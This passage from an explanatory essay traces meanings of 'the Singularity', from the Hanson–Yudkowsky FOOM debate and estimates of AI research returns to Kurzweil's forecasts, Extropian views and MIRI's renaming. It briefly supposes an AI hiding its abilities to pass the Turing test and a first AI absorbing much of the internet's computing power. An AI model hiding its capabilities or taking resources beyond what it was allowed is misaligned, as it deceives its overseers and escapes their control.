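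An explosion does not require p to be above 1 either. If k is 10 per year instead of 0.5, the curve for p = 0.5 reaches 100 in 1.8 years, sooner than the curve for p = 2 in the table. In a reply to the computer scientist Drew McDermott, Muehlhauser (2012) wrote that an intelligence explosion requires "merely that a program self-improve to vastly outperform humans". By that standard, a large enough jump in pace would qualify even if each later doubling took longer than the one before. It would not strictly fit the explosion definition, because the gains would no longer be speeding each other up, but that difference might not matter to the people living through it.

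### The FOOM debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed the argument on a blog in late 2008. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) collected the posts in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Both thought that machine intelligence could eventually transform the world, but they disagreed about whether the explosion would happen inside one project or spread across the whole economy.

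Yudkowsky thought that a single AI could improve its own design until it was more capable than the rest of the world put together, perhaps within weeks or less. He reasoned that fairly modest changes to the brains of our ape-like ancestors had produced humans, who build cities and rockets, so a few deep insights about how to think might make an AI much more capable. People had improved their tools and ideas while thinking with the same brains, but an AI that rewrote itself would also improve its ability to make further improvements.

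In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a post from that period, Yudkowsky explained why this had not already happened at Intel, whose engineers use computer chips to design better ones. He doubted that Moore's law would run ten times as fast if the engineers had computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, which would let them use the speed but not copy the technology. They would still think at their usual speed. Faster chips speed up the whole process only when the engineers themselves run on the chips, as in the series from 1996.

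Hanson reasoned from the history of economic growth. Farming and then industry each made the world economy grow far faster, but no single farm or factory took over the world, because other people copied the new methods or traded for the products. He expected most progress in AI to come from many small improvements and large stores of knowledge, which developers could share or sell, rather than from a few insights that one team could keep to itself. He therefore expected an AI project that tried to do everything alone to fall behind those that traded.

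The word "FOOM", which imitates the sound of an explosion, became the short name for Yudkowsky's side. Yudkowsky had used it in 2007, Hanson titled one of the 2008 posts "AI Go Foom", and it appeared on the book's cover. People now use it for an explosion that is both very fast and local, so it is too narrow to be a good synonym for "intelligence explosion". Hanson could reject FOOM and still expect machines to make the economy grow much faster.

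Yudkowsky later treated the question as one for economics in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asking what returns an AI would get from reinvesting its cognitive abilities in improving itself. He called the subject an open problem.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the returns are probably too low. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. This would take a long period of very rapid growth. Thorstad points out that even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Most proponents expect faster growth, and he argues that such an extraordinary claim needs correspondingly strong evidence.

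He does not find it in Chalmers. The comparison between Turing and an average person is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries remained. It also confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but unable to design a computer. Both criticisms are right. The example may show that returns were once high, but Chalmers needs them to stay high for dozens of generations.

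Thorstad also examines a model from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The model sets the speed of improvement equal to the design effort going into the system divided by "recalcitrance", the effort each further unit of intelligence takes. Effort rises in proportion to the system's intelligence, so constant recalcitrance gives the growth equation with p = 1. Bostrom also considers recalcitrance that falls as intelligence rises, which gives p = 2. Intelligence then increases a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

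Bostrom supported this by supposing that AI systems had been doubling in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant. Economists have found that the research needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He sees this as one case of a general rule that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, for example, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, and by the 2000s they approved fewer than one.

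The figures refute Bostrom's assumption, but they don't show that a feedback loop would die out. At one doubling every two years, chips doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. If the effort per doubling rose eighteenfold over that period, each doubling took on average only about 15% more work than the one before. A loop slows down only if the work more than doubles each time. Ideas were getting harder to find, but far too slowly to stop an explosion if each doubling of the chips had also doubled the research going into them.

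Thorstad doubts that better hardware adds so much intelligence. The number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but it would be odd to conclude that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, counters Good's argument with a similar chart for chess, which shows engines gaining Elo points at a nearly constant rate for over thirty years.

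The Elo scale is logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so steady gains in points mean exponential gains in odds. Chalmers had noted that an argument which works on one measure of intelligence may fail on a logarithmic version of it. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure that has grown exponentially. One answer is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a growth rate that implies the horizon doubles about every four months. But a task that takes twice as long doesn't necessarily require twice the intelligence, and the same paper attributes only 46% of the growth to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power.

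The loop can also continue when intelligence doesn't grow in proportion to hardware, as long as the amount of useful research does. An AI company with twice as much computing power can run twice as many copies of its best system, and so do roughly twice as much research without any of the copies being smarter. Progress won't quite double, because the copies will duplicate some of each other's work.

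Bottlenecks are harder to get around. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. It seems unlikely, for example, that every step in building a chip factory could become thousands of times faster. Thorstad concludes that one persistent bottleneck would be enough to slow an explosion. A large explosion might still be possible, since AI progress at ten times its present speed would fit a decade of progress at today's rate into a year.

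### The strength of the software loop

The bottleneck in chip-making would matter less if AI could improve quickly using existing chips. Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines this possibility in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It imagines a system that can do all the work of an AI researcher while the supply of hardware stays fixed.

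A toy model in the report starts with one artificial researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two researchers. Ideas get harder to find, so each further doubling of efficiency takes more papers than the last. If each takes three times as many, the first three doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, they take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month, and the model's efficiency becomes infinite after eight months.

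Forethought summarizes the returns to research as r, the number of times software doubles when total research doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. If hardware is fixed and research labour rises in step with software, r corresponds to p = 2 − 1/r in the growth equation, so r = 1 and p = 1 are the same threshold.

Researchers can estimate r today by comparing the growth of AI efficiency with the growth in human research effort. The research group Epoch put it at 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates in other fields ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve one type of logic problem. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives a broader estimate of 1.2 for AI software, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

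That range covers almost every outcome anyone has argued for. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 89% as long as the last, and the model reaches infinity in a little over nine months. If r is 3.6, it reaches infinity in under three months. If r is 0.4, each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last, and only three fit into the first year. But a loop below the threshold can still improve software quickly for a while. Forethought calculates that with r at 0.7, software would become about 30 times better in a little under a year, which it compares to the recent yearly improvement of leading systems from software and hardware combined.

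The newest figures are just as close to the threshold of 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, puts the growth rate of AI efficiency at fixed tasks at 0.92 a year and that of research labour at 0.86. Dividing the first by the second gives an r of about 1.07, so each doubling would take about 96% as long as the last. The plausible range for efficiency growth alone is 0.42 to 2.02, so r could be above or below 1.

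More data of the same kind may not settle the matter. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that existing estimates of r measure how efficiently developers can train AI systems, but the number of artificial researchers also depends on how efficiently the systems run once trained. The estimates also come from years in which computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from the additional computing power. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, is much more beneficial when training uses a lot of computing power than when it uses little. If other discoveries are like this, software research will become less productive once computing power stops growing.

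AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is near 0, more of one input is useless without more of the other, as with drivers and trucks. When it is well above 1, plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the elasticity between computing power and research labour with two models. In the baseline model, the two are strong substitutes, so millions of artificial researchers could make rapid progress on fixed hardware. In the second, which allows for the growing size of the experiments that leading companies need, the elasticity is about 0, so the extra researchers would mostly be idle for lack of computing power.

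This is probably the most important disagreement about a software explosion, because an elasticity near 0 would stop it even if r were high. Researchers might get round the shortage by learning to predict the results of large experiments from small ones, or by finding improvements that need no experiments. More efficient software would also reduce the compute each experiment needs. Nobody has yet shown that these would be enough.

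### Three types of explosion

An intelligence explosion could still happen if the software feedback loop died out, because AI could also improve the hardware. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops: AI writes better AI software, AI designs better chips, and AI and robots build more chips, along with the factories and mines needed to make them. They expect AI to take over the work in that order, which gives three types of explosion, each adding a loop to the one before.

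| Type of explosion | Work that AI takes over | Slowest step | Chance of accelerating | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | training new models (months) | about 50% | about 12 factors of ten |
| AI-technology | AI research and chip research | producing the new chips (many months) | about 75% | about 18 factors of ten |
| Full-stack | all of this and chip production | building factories (years) | about 90% | about 23 factors of ten |

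The room for growth is measured in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it. A 1,000-fold increase has recently corresponded to about one jump in ability like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so the software loop alone might bring four such jumps before reaching physical limits. Capturing all the sun's energy would add roughly another nine factors of ten to the full-stack figure. These numbers are very rough, and the chances ignore regulation, war and anything else people might do to slow progress.

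The chances rise down the table because hardware research has given better returns than software research. According to figures cited by Davidson and colleagues, each doubling of hardware research yielded about five doublings of computing power per dollar. If AI could do all of that research, and its output rose in proportion to computing power, p would be about 1.8, not far below the 2 that Thorstad criticized Bostrom for assuming. But the historical research also used laboratories and expensive equipment, so the returns to thinking alone are lower. In the production loop, doubling the number of robots doubles how many new robots they can build, so p is about 1 without any improvement in their design.

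The explosions most likely to accelerate therefore also start the most slowly. Davidson and colleagues describe one scenario in which the software loop and chip research are too weak on their own, and a full-stack explosion begins at about the pace of AI progress in 2020–2024 and then speeds up. In another, software quickly improves about a thousandfold, then stalls until new chips and factories catch up.

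The three types also help clarify the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky. A software explosion could take place inside one company, which is close to what Yudkowsky described. A full-stack explosion would need mines, power stations and factories in many countries, and their owners would share in the power it created, which is closer to Hanson's picture. Both men could have been right about different stages of the same process. Davidson and colleagues consider the most extreme version of FOOM, a jump from human-level AI to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days, very unlikely, because computing power is limited and a new leading model takes about three months to train. They add that recent language models are arguably already human-level by the standards of the earlier debate, and that superintelligence did not immediately follow.

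Davidson and colleagues also use "intelligence explosion" loosely. They set no minimum speed, and they would count a large, sudden increase in the pace of AI progress even if progress did not accelerate any further.

They credit the idea to Good and don't use the word "Singularity". The titles of the other recent studies of r and of computing bottlenecks also leave it out, and all use "intelligence explosion". In 2010 Chalmers still called the explosion the core sense of "singularity" and used the word in a title. Thorstad kept the word in 2024, but as the name of a hypothesis he argued against. Researchers who think an explosion is a serious possibility have mostly gone back to Good's 1965 term.

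## The Singularity as accelerating progress, and why researchers dropped the word

The acceleration definition treats AI as the latest stage of accelerating progress that began long before computers. It doesn't require a chain reaction among machines. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who built early systems for recognizing text and speech and now works at Google, traces the acceleration back to the first living cells. His books probably introduced more people to the word "Singularity" than Vinge's essay did.

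### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that people underestimate future change because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight. He estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles about every ten years, so the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000.

That total comes out if each decade counts at the pace reached by its end, so the first ten years count at twice the pace of 2000, the next ten at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times. Treating the growth as continuous gives about 14,800 years, which would be just as dramatic. The bigger problem is that there is no agreed way to measure a "year of progress", and the ten-year doubling depends on which events a historian counts as major advances.

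Two feedback loops drive the acceleration in Kurzweil's account. People use the methods from one stage of technology to create the next, as engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. A technology that works well also attracts more money and talent. The first loop produces exponential growth, and the second keeps increasing the growth rate, producing what Kurzweil calls "double" exponential growth.

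No single technology grows like this for long. Each one improves slowly, then quickly, and then levels off as it reaches its limits, so its progress follows an S-shaped curve. Kurzweil claims that another technology then takes over and the overall trend continues. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 at the latest but thought computers would keep improving.

His best evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, which shows how much computing speed $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. The machines span five technologies (mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits). The speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and it was doubling every year by 2001. The trend is impressive because it survived four changes of technology, but the chart covers only computing,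 while Kurzweil's law covers technology in general. Thorstad cites the American drug industry, which got fewer new drugs per research dollar over several of the same decades.

Sandberg puts the law into equations. If technology advances in proportion to the world's knowledge W, and knowledge grows in proportion to the pace of technology, then W′ = aW, where W′ is the growth rate of W and a is a constant, and W grows exponentially. Kurzweil adds computing resources that grow exponentially on their own, so that W′ = a·e^(kt)·W, where k is the growth rate of the resources and t is time. This gives the double exponential, which rises extremely fast but is finite on every date.

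Sandberg asks why resources should grow at a fixed rate regardless of knowledge. If better knowledge also enlarged the economy that pays for computers, the equation could reach infinity on a definite date, like the growth equations with increasing returns. Kurzweil thought such strong returns hard to justify. In a discussion with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, he argued that the Internet does not become twice as valuable to him when it has twice as many users, and he thought infinite information so unlikely that he ruled out any faster curve. His smooth curve therefore depends on a judgement about returns, much as the intelligence explosion does.

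Kurzweil does expect intelligence to improve itself. He imagines a thousand scientists who are each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and think a thousand times faster. They would find ways to become even smarter and faster, and once they thought a million times faster, an hour would bring a century of progress. Good would have called this an explosion, but Kurzweil sees it as a later part of the same curve, because people have always used their tools to build better ones.

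### 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil puts two dates on this curve. In 1999 he predicted that by 2029 an AI would pass the Turing test by conversing in text so well that people cannot tell it from a human. He has a bet on this with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under stricter rules than usual. Kurzweil thinks an AI able to pass would have to hide its abilities, since solving any mathematics problem instantly would give it away. He therefore expects AI to be far beyond the best humans in most fields by 2029, but he doesn't call that the Singularity.

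Kurzweil reserves the term "Singularity" for 2045. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes his 2005 definition of it as a future period of technological change so fast and deep "that human life will be irreversibly transformed". The review calls this vaguer than the earlier definitions, which were about machine superintelligence. The criticism is fair, because Kurzweil's definition could also describe the Industrial Revolution.

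The calculation behind the date is more definite. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, describes it as an extrapolation of hardware plus a guess at how much computing would greatly disrupt society. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10^17 calculations per second by the early 2030s. If the world spent a trillion dollars a year on computing by then, each year's purchases would add 10^26 calculations per second. He estimated one human brain at 10^16, so each year's new computers would match the computing power of ten billion brains, or roughly all of humanity.

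That would be a natural place to put the Singularity, but Kurzweil chose 2045, when he expected new computers to be about a billion times more powerful than all human brains combined. The choice of a billion doesn't follow from the curve. At the pace his forecast implies, a threshold of a million would have given a date around 2040, and a trillion around 2050.

A plain exponential curve cannot by itself be used to date the Singularity, because it has the same shape everywhere. The point where it seems to bend upwards, or "knee", depends on where the graph ends. If a quantity doubles every year, a graph of its first 20 years looks flat for a long time and then rises steeply. On a graph of the first 40 years, that steep part looks flat, because the value at year 20 is about a millionth of the value at year 40.

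For more than twenty years, Kurzweil has placed the present near the bend in the curve. In 2001 he compared computing to the old story in which an emperor promises one grain of rice for the first square of a chessboard and twice as many for each square after that. The emperor can easily supply the first half of the board, but the second half ruins him. Computers had by then doubled in performance slightly more than 32 times, so they had just entered the second half. In 2005, *The Singularity Is Near* described the main trends as beginning to reach the "knee of the curve". The 2024 sequel says the sharply steepening part began in the early 2020s. On an exponential curve, each of these statements can look right at the time.

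Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that, mathematically, there would be "no discontinuity, no rupture", and that the growth would only look like a rupture to people with today's brains. The best defence of his definition is that if human understanding stays fixed while technology speeds up, people will at some point be unable to follow it, even if the curve has no break. But then the Singularity depends on human limits as much as on the curve, and a billionfold increase in computing is only a rough guess at where those limits lie.

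### What the 2024 book changed

In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil kept both dates but shifted the emphasis of his definition from a period of very rapid change to the event of merging with AI. He expects that during the 2030s people will connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain that handles abstract thought, to computers in the cloud, where artificial neurons will work as extra layers of the brain. By 2045, he expects people to have extended their minds many millions of times over. The 2005 book already included the idea of a merger, but the sequel puts it in the subtitle, *When We Merge with AI*.

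Kurzweil also became more cautious about describing life after the Singularity. In 2001 he thought people could already make "meaningful statements" about it. In 2024 he wrote that nobody can say with confidence what it will be like, and that he uses the word "Singularity" as a metaphor for our inability to comprehend such a change. This is closer to Vinge's view, although Kurzweil expects people to become smarter quickly enough to adapt.

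Kurzweil's forecasts for computing power have slipped more than his dates. The sequel reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power in 2023 as in 2005, which is one doubling every sixteen months. In 2001 he had put the doubling time at one year and expected it to keep shrinking. Even a constant doubling time of one year would have given a factor of about 260,000. The prices show exponential growth over these years, but not the exponential increase in the growth rate that he expected.

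At sixteen months per doubling, a billionfold improvement takes 40 years, so falling computer prices alone would not get from humanity's total in the early 2030s to a billion times that by 2045. Kurzweil could reply that companies now spend much more on computing and that AI software has improved. Still, he describes the world as on schedule. His predicted multiple has also varied. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his forecasts, quotes him as expecting people to multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by 2045, compared with millions of times in the sequel. Since the multiple changed a thousandfold while the date stayed the same, the date is probably more a slogan than the result of a calculation.

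This is a problem for treating 2045 as the date of a distinct event, but not for the 2029 forecast, which is about what AI can do and which observers will be able to check.

### The time of fastest progress

An older version of the acceleration definition does have a special point. The Extropians, whom Yudkowsky criticized for it, were a libertarian-leaning group of technological optimists who published a magazine from 1988. Extropy Institute's *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* starts, like Kurzweil, from a feedback loop. Farming allowed the population to grow, and a larger population had more brains to invent the next technology. But the FAQ expects progress to slow down as it approaches fundamental limits, such as the speed of light. Progress must therefore be fastest at some point, which the FAQ calls the Singularity because it happens only once in history.

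The model is the logistic curve, which Sandberg writes as X′ = r(K − X)X, where X is how much people know, K is how much there is to know, and r is a constant. While X is small, K − X hardly changes, so knowledge grows almost exponentially. Knowledge grows fastest when X reaches half of K. This is the inflection point, where the curve stops bending upwards and starts to bend downwards.

Yudkowsky complained that this definition comes with no argument and has no consequences. The first objection is a little unfair, since the FAQ derives the peak from two premises, that progress feeds on itself and that it has limits. The definition also has a consequence, because after the peak each decade would bring less change than the one before, and people could start to get used to the new world.

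But the peak would be hard to recognize. A society that knows 1% of what there is to know sees growth almost identical to an exponential, so it cannot tell from the curve how far away the ceiling is. The peak also depends on what is measured. On a logistic curve, knowledge grows by the largest amount at the halfway point, but its percentage growth, the measure economists normally use, is r(K − X), which is highest at the start and then falls.

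Researchers have not settled which curve fits the historical data. Sandberg recounts that the forecaster Theodore Modis collected turning points in the history of the universe and fitted a logistic curve to their complexity, which put the present about halfway up. Kurzweil plotted the same data and concluded that the rate of change was doubling every decade. Modis replied by questioning whether the data were independent and criticizing Kurzweil's method. D. J. LePoire fitted a logistic curve to discoveries in physics and found the midpoint in 1925, which would put the Singularity in physics a century ago.

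The FAQ gives 2035 as the most common guess for the "near edge" of the Singularity. It reaches this date by assuming that the brain handles 10^17 bits per second and that, in 1998, the cost of hiring one engineer would buy computers with about 1/50,000 of that capacity. Closing the gap takes about 16 doublings, or 32 years at one doubling every two years. This calculation estimates when computers will rival brains, which is the sort of threshold Kurzweil used, but not when progress will peak and begin to slow.

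### A popular word, and the "Rapture" joke

As Kurzweil's version spread, people began to use the word for technologies with no obvious connection to superhuman minds. In 2008 he and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University, an unaccredited institution in Silicon Valley. Its courses for executives and entrepreneurs covered "exponential technologies", including AI, robotics, biotechnology and 3D printing, and a student could take one without hearing Good's argument. Using the word this way makes sense if the Singularity is the steep part of a general curve of progress. By the time of Kurzweil's sequel, the cost of sequencing a human genome had fallen by about 99.997%, a steeper drop than that of computer prices since 2005.

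The same year, *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of a large engineering society, published a special issue on the Singularity. It included a table of the different meanings people gave the word, and opinions from well-known scientists. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who said that being able to imagine a future isn't evidence that it is likely, and gave the domed cities and jet-packs imagined in his childhood as examples. Its reply is that the question is one of probability, and that some science fiction does come true. Pinker's point works well against anyone who merely describes a future, but Kurzweil had data on computing, so his critics need to explain why the trend will stop or why it won't have the effects he predicts.

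The best-known insult for the Singularity is "the rapture of the nerds", which alludes to a Christian belief that God will suddenly take the faithful up to heaven. A character in Ken MacLeod's 1998 novel *The Cassini Division* uses a version of it. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits, also made the joke. The *Transhuman Page*, a website from the movement, quotes a mock glossary that defines the Singularity as "The Techno-Rapture" and as a black hole in the Extropian worldview.

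Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued the comparison seriously in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He found the same pattern in Moravec, Kurzweil and similar writers as in ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. The writers feel alienated from the world, expect a transformed one to replace it, and expect people to receive new bodies fit to live there. In the modern version, those bodies are software and machines instead of heavenly bodies.

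Kurzweil's books fit this pattern fairly well. One is called *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and its sequel describes humans as on their way from animals to "transcendent beings". In the sequel's last stage of history, intelligence spreads through the universe and turns ordinary matter into computers. Other scholars have extended the comparison to fears as well as hopes. Geraci and Robinson's *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* presents a paper on both existential hope and existential despair, and others on existential risk and mind uploading.

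A forecast can resemble a religious prophecy and still be correct. If Geraci is right about why people find the Singularity attractive, that is a reason to check their arguments carefully. Kurzweil's forecast also differs from prophecy in that it makes measurable claims that can turn out wrong, as his claim about ever-faster doublings has so far. The comparison fits some versions of the Singularity much better than others. Good worried about whether the machine would be docile and didn't promise anyone a new body, and Hanson's predictions are largely about how quickly the economy will double. The religious reading is most damaging when a writer treats the outcome as guaranteed. *Machines of Loving Grace* criticizes Kurzweil for presenting his law as proof that the Singularity is inevitable, although Kurzweil also warns in the sequel that human survival is in question if people handle the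 dangers badly.

### The Singularity Institute changes its name

In January 2013 the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Singularity University had bought the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, the month before. According to the announcement (MIRI, 2013), the institute agreed as part of the deal to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organizations.

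The announcement attributes the new name partly to the institute's market research, in which researchers said they might feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded too narrow or "partisan". They advised picking something general in case the work changed. The institute was also moving towards technical research, having passed its training in rationality to another organization. The announcement does not criticize the old word for having become vague or having religious overtones, and it notes that staff and supporters had good associations with the old name. The institute's mission remained to make sure that "the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society".

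Some supporters thought the word itself was a problem. One reader, commenting on *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, a discussion of the change, welcomed it because the word had "pretty much lost its meaning" and gave newcomers strange first impressions. The institute never adopted this as a reason. But the two organizations could be confused only because both used the word, the institute for smarter-than-human AI and the other for fast-moving technology in general, and the institute gave it up.

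### Bostrom's reasons

Bostrom (2014) rejected the word "singularity" in *Superintelligence* because people had used it in many different senses and it had acquired "an unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". Most of these meanings and associations were irrelevant to his argument, so he thought more precise terms would make it clearer. He wanted to keep the idea of an intelligence explosion, particularly the prospect of machine superintelligence.

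He also set aside the acceleration argument, after giving a version that doesn't depend on a smooth curve. By Hanson's estimates, the world economy doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years under industry. The growth rate was roughly steady within each period and jumped between them. Another jump of similar size would make the economy double about every two weeks. Bostrom remarks that this is hard to imagine without minds much faster and more efficient than biological ones.

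But he gives the pattern little weight, and says the case for taking machine intelligence seriously need not rely on fitting curves to past growth. This is sensible, since two previous jumps are a very small sample. It also protects his argument from the objections to Kurzweil, whose main evidence is the falling price of computers. A machine that could improve its own design might still do so if prices stopped falling.

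Journalists and reviewers took less notice of the distinction. The magazine *Pacific Standard* reviewed the book under the headline *The Singularity Could Destroy Us All*. The *Review of Superintelligence* (2016) still described "the singularity" as the back story of Bostrom's argument, and objected that real technology develops through a complicated exchange between research, development and use. Its example is the paperless office, which researchers at Xerox PARC reasonably predicted. Paper use first grew enormously, and the paperless office had still not quite arrived when the review appeared. This is a good objection to forecasts of smooth progress, but it is less effective against Bostrom's book, which doesn't rely on them.

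People were still arguing in 2022 and 2023 about whether the word "Singularity" was useful. Most researchers now prefer Good's term, "intelligence explosion", which has also come to cover part of what Kurzweil meant by "the Singularity". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) is mainly about the possibility that AI will compress a century of technological progress into a few years. In 2001 Kurzweil expected the next century's worth of progress to take 25 years, and he used "the Singularity" for what this acceleration would lead to.

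## The Singularity as the creation of a greater-than-human mind

On the superhuman-mind definition, the Singularity is the creation of a mind smarter than any human. Very fast progress and a future that nobody can foresee might follow, but the definition requires neither. A person could therefore doubt both Kurzweil's curves and Good's intelligence explosion and still expect the Singularity.

### Bostrom's question and Vinge's answer

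Bostrom drew this distinction in his 1998 comment on Vinge, which appears in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (2013). He had noticed that authors used "the singularity" for different things, and that the same author sometimes used it for more than one. He gave names to three of the meanings:

- Verticality is a point in time at which technology develops extremely fast.
- Superintelligence is the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence.
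- Unpredictability is a point in time beyond which people can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

Vinge seemed to believe in all three, but Bostrom could not tell how many of them belonged to the definition. Suppose superintelligence arrives and progress becomes extremely fast, but people can still predict a good deal about the future. Bostrom asked whether this would mean that there had been no Singularity, or that there had been one and Vinge was mistaken about its nature. He called this "a purely verbal question", but thought a clear answer would stop people from talking past each other.

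Ordinary language allows both answers. When Comet Kohoutek turned out much fainter in 1973 than the public had expected, people concluded that the forecasts were wrong, but they still accepted that the comet had arrived. If an economist forecasts a recession and the economy keeps growing, however, there is no recession, because falling output is part of what the word means. Unpredictability could likewise be either something people expect of the Singularity or part of what the word means.

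Bostrom's own examples suggest that he hadn't fully settled the matter. If engineers had nanotechnology, meaning machines that can assemble almost anything from molecules, but no superintelligence, he expected very fast progress by the standards of 1998 but no Singularity. If there were superintelligence without nanotechnology, he thought there might still be one. These verdicts make superintelligence the more important of the two technologies, but his reasons were about speed, and he still seemed to expect a Singularity to be fast. Without superintelligence, people would face huge design problems, and it would take several years before nanotechnology made most things. With superintelligence, important features of the world might change in a very short time.

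Vinge replied that verticality, the speed of the change, was "just a plausible side effect of the creation of superintelligence". He agreed that nanotechnology alone would not lead to a Singularity. Without smarter minds, he expected tools and design problems to become so complex that progress would level off. In his 1993 paper, he had already called the creation of entities with greater than human intelligence the "precise cause" of the coming change.

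Vinge's two-point summary from September 1998 also omits speed, mentioning only the creation of superhuman intelligence and the less understandable progress that would result. In the same message, he divided the possibilities into no Singularity, a Singularity with a hard takeoff, and one with a soft takeoff. He thought a very hard takeoff was most likely, though he hoped for a slow one because it would be much safer. So he would not have called a slow Singularity a contradiction.

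Vinge only partly answered Bostrom about unpredictability. If people could follow a superhuman mind's inventions as easily as they followed the steam engine, the first point of Vinge's summary would be true and the second false. He didn't say whether that would still be a Singularity. The 1993 paper also describes the new minds as the cause of the change, which differs slightly from saying that their creation is the change.

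Hanson was disappointed with the summary. He complained that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon superhuman minds would come and how quickly things would then change, but wouldn't defend them because they weren't part of his concept. This is a fair complaint about the debate, since Hanson wanted to examine those opinions, but it is not much of an objection to the concept. A shared definition can help people debate predictions without including them. For example, economists roughly agree on what a recession is, which helps them argue about when the next one will start and how bad it will be.

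### The Singularity Institute's version

The Singularity Institute defined the Singularity solely as the creation of a smarter mind, which Vinge had not quite done. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Major site upgrade at singinst.org*, announced on 1 October that the institute had replaced an outdated introduction with a page called *What is the Singularity?* In a copy of the page that a blogger posted in 2010, the institute defends its definition by distinguishing smarter minds from faster and self-improving ones.

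The institute thought minds could differ hugely in speed. Signals in the fastest human neurons travel at about 150 metres per second, two million times slower than light, and most neurons fire at most 200 times per second, while computer chips of the time ran at two billion cycles per second. A mind running a million times faster than a human one would experience a year every 31 seconds, and all the time since Socrates in under 22 hours. But the institute thought speed mattered less than quality, and suspected that people talk about faster brains mostly because they are easier to describe than better minds.

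The institute's evidence for the importance of quality was much the same comparison with apes that Yudkowsky later used against Hanson. Human brains are about three times larger than chimpanzee brains, with a prefrontal cortex about six times larger, and the institute put the similarity in DNA at 98.4%. The remaining 1.6% of a 3-billion-letter genome is 48 million letters, or 12 million bytes at two bits per letter, about as much data as a few phone photos.

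The institute concluded that the key moment is the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence, not recursive self-improvement. It held that one mind significantly beyond what is humanly possible "would represent a Singularity", even though it expected many further improvements.

The comparison with chimpanzees shows that a modest change to a brain can have enormous effects, but it doesn't show that a single improved mind would have them. The institute dates the last real improvement in intelligence to about a hundred thousand years ago. For most of the time since, people lived by hunting and gathering, and life changed little from one century to the next. The first person with a modern brain probably lived and died much like their neighbors. People with better brains transformed the world only after there were many of them and they had passed knowledge down for thousands of generations.

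A superhuman machine would have advantages that the first modern humans lacked. It could read most of what people have written, and its owners could copy it. The institute also pointed out that the first AI might buy, rent or otherwise absorb a large share of the computing power on the internet, perhaps hundreds or thousands of times as much as it began with. These advantages are good reasons to expect large effects, but the effects depend on what the machine and its owners do after its creation. If its builders soon switched it off and never tried again, the Singularity would still have happened by the institute's definition, even though hardly anything would have changed.

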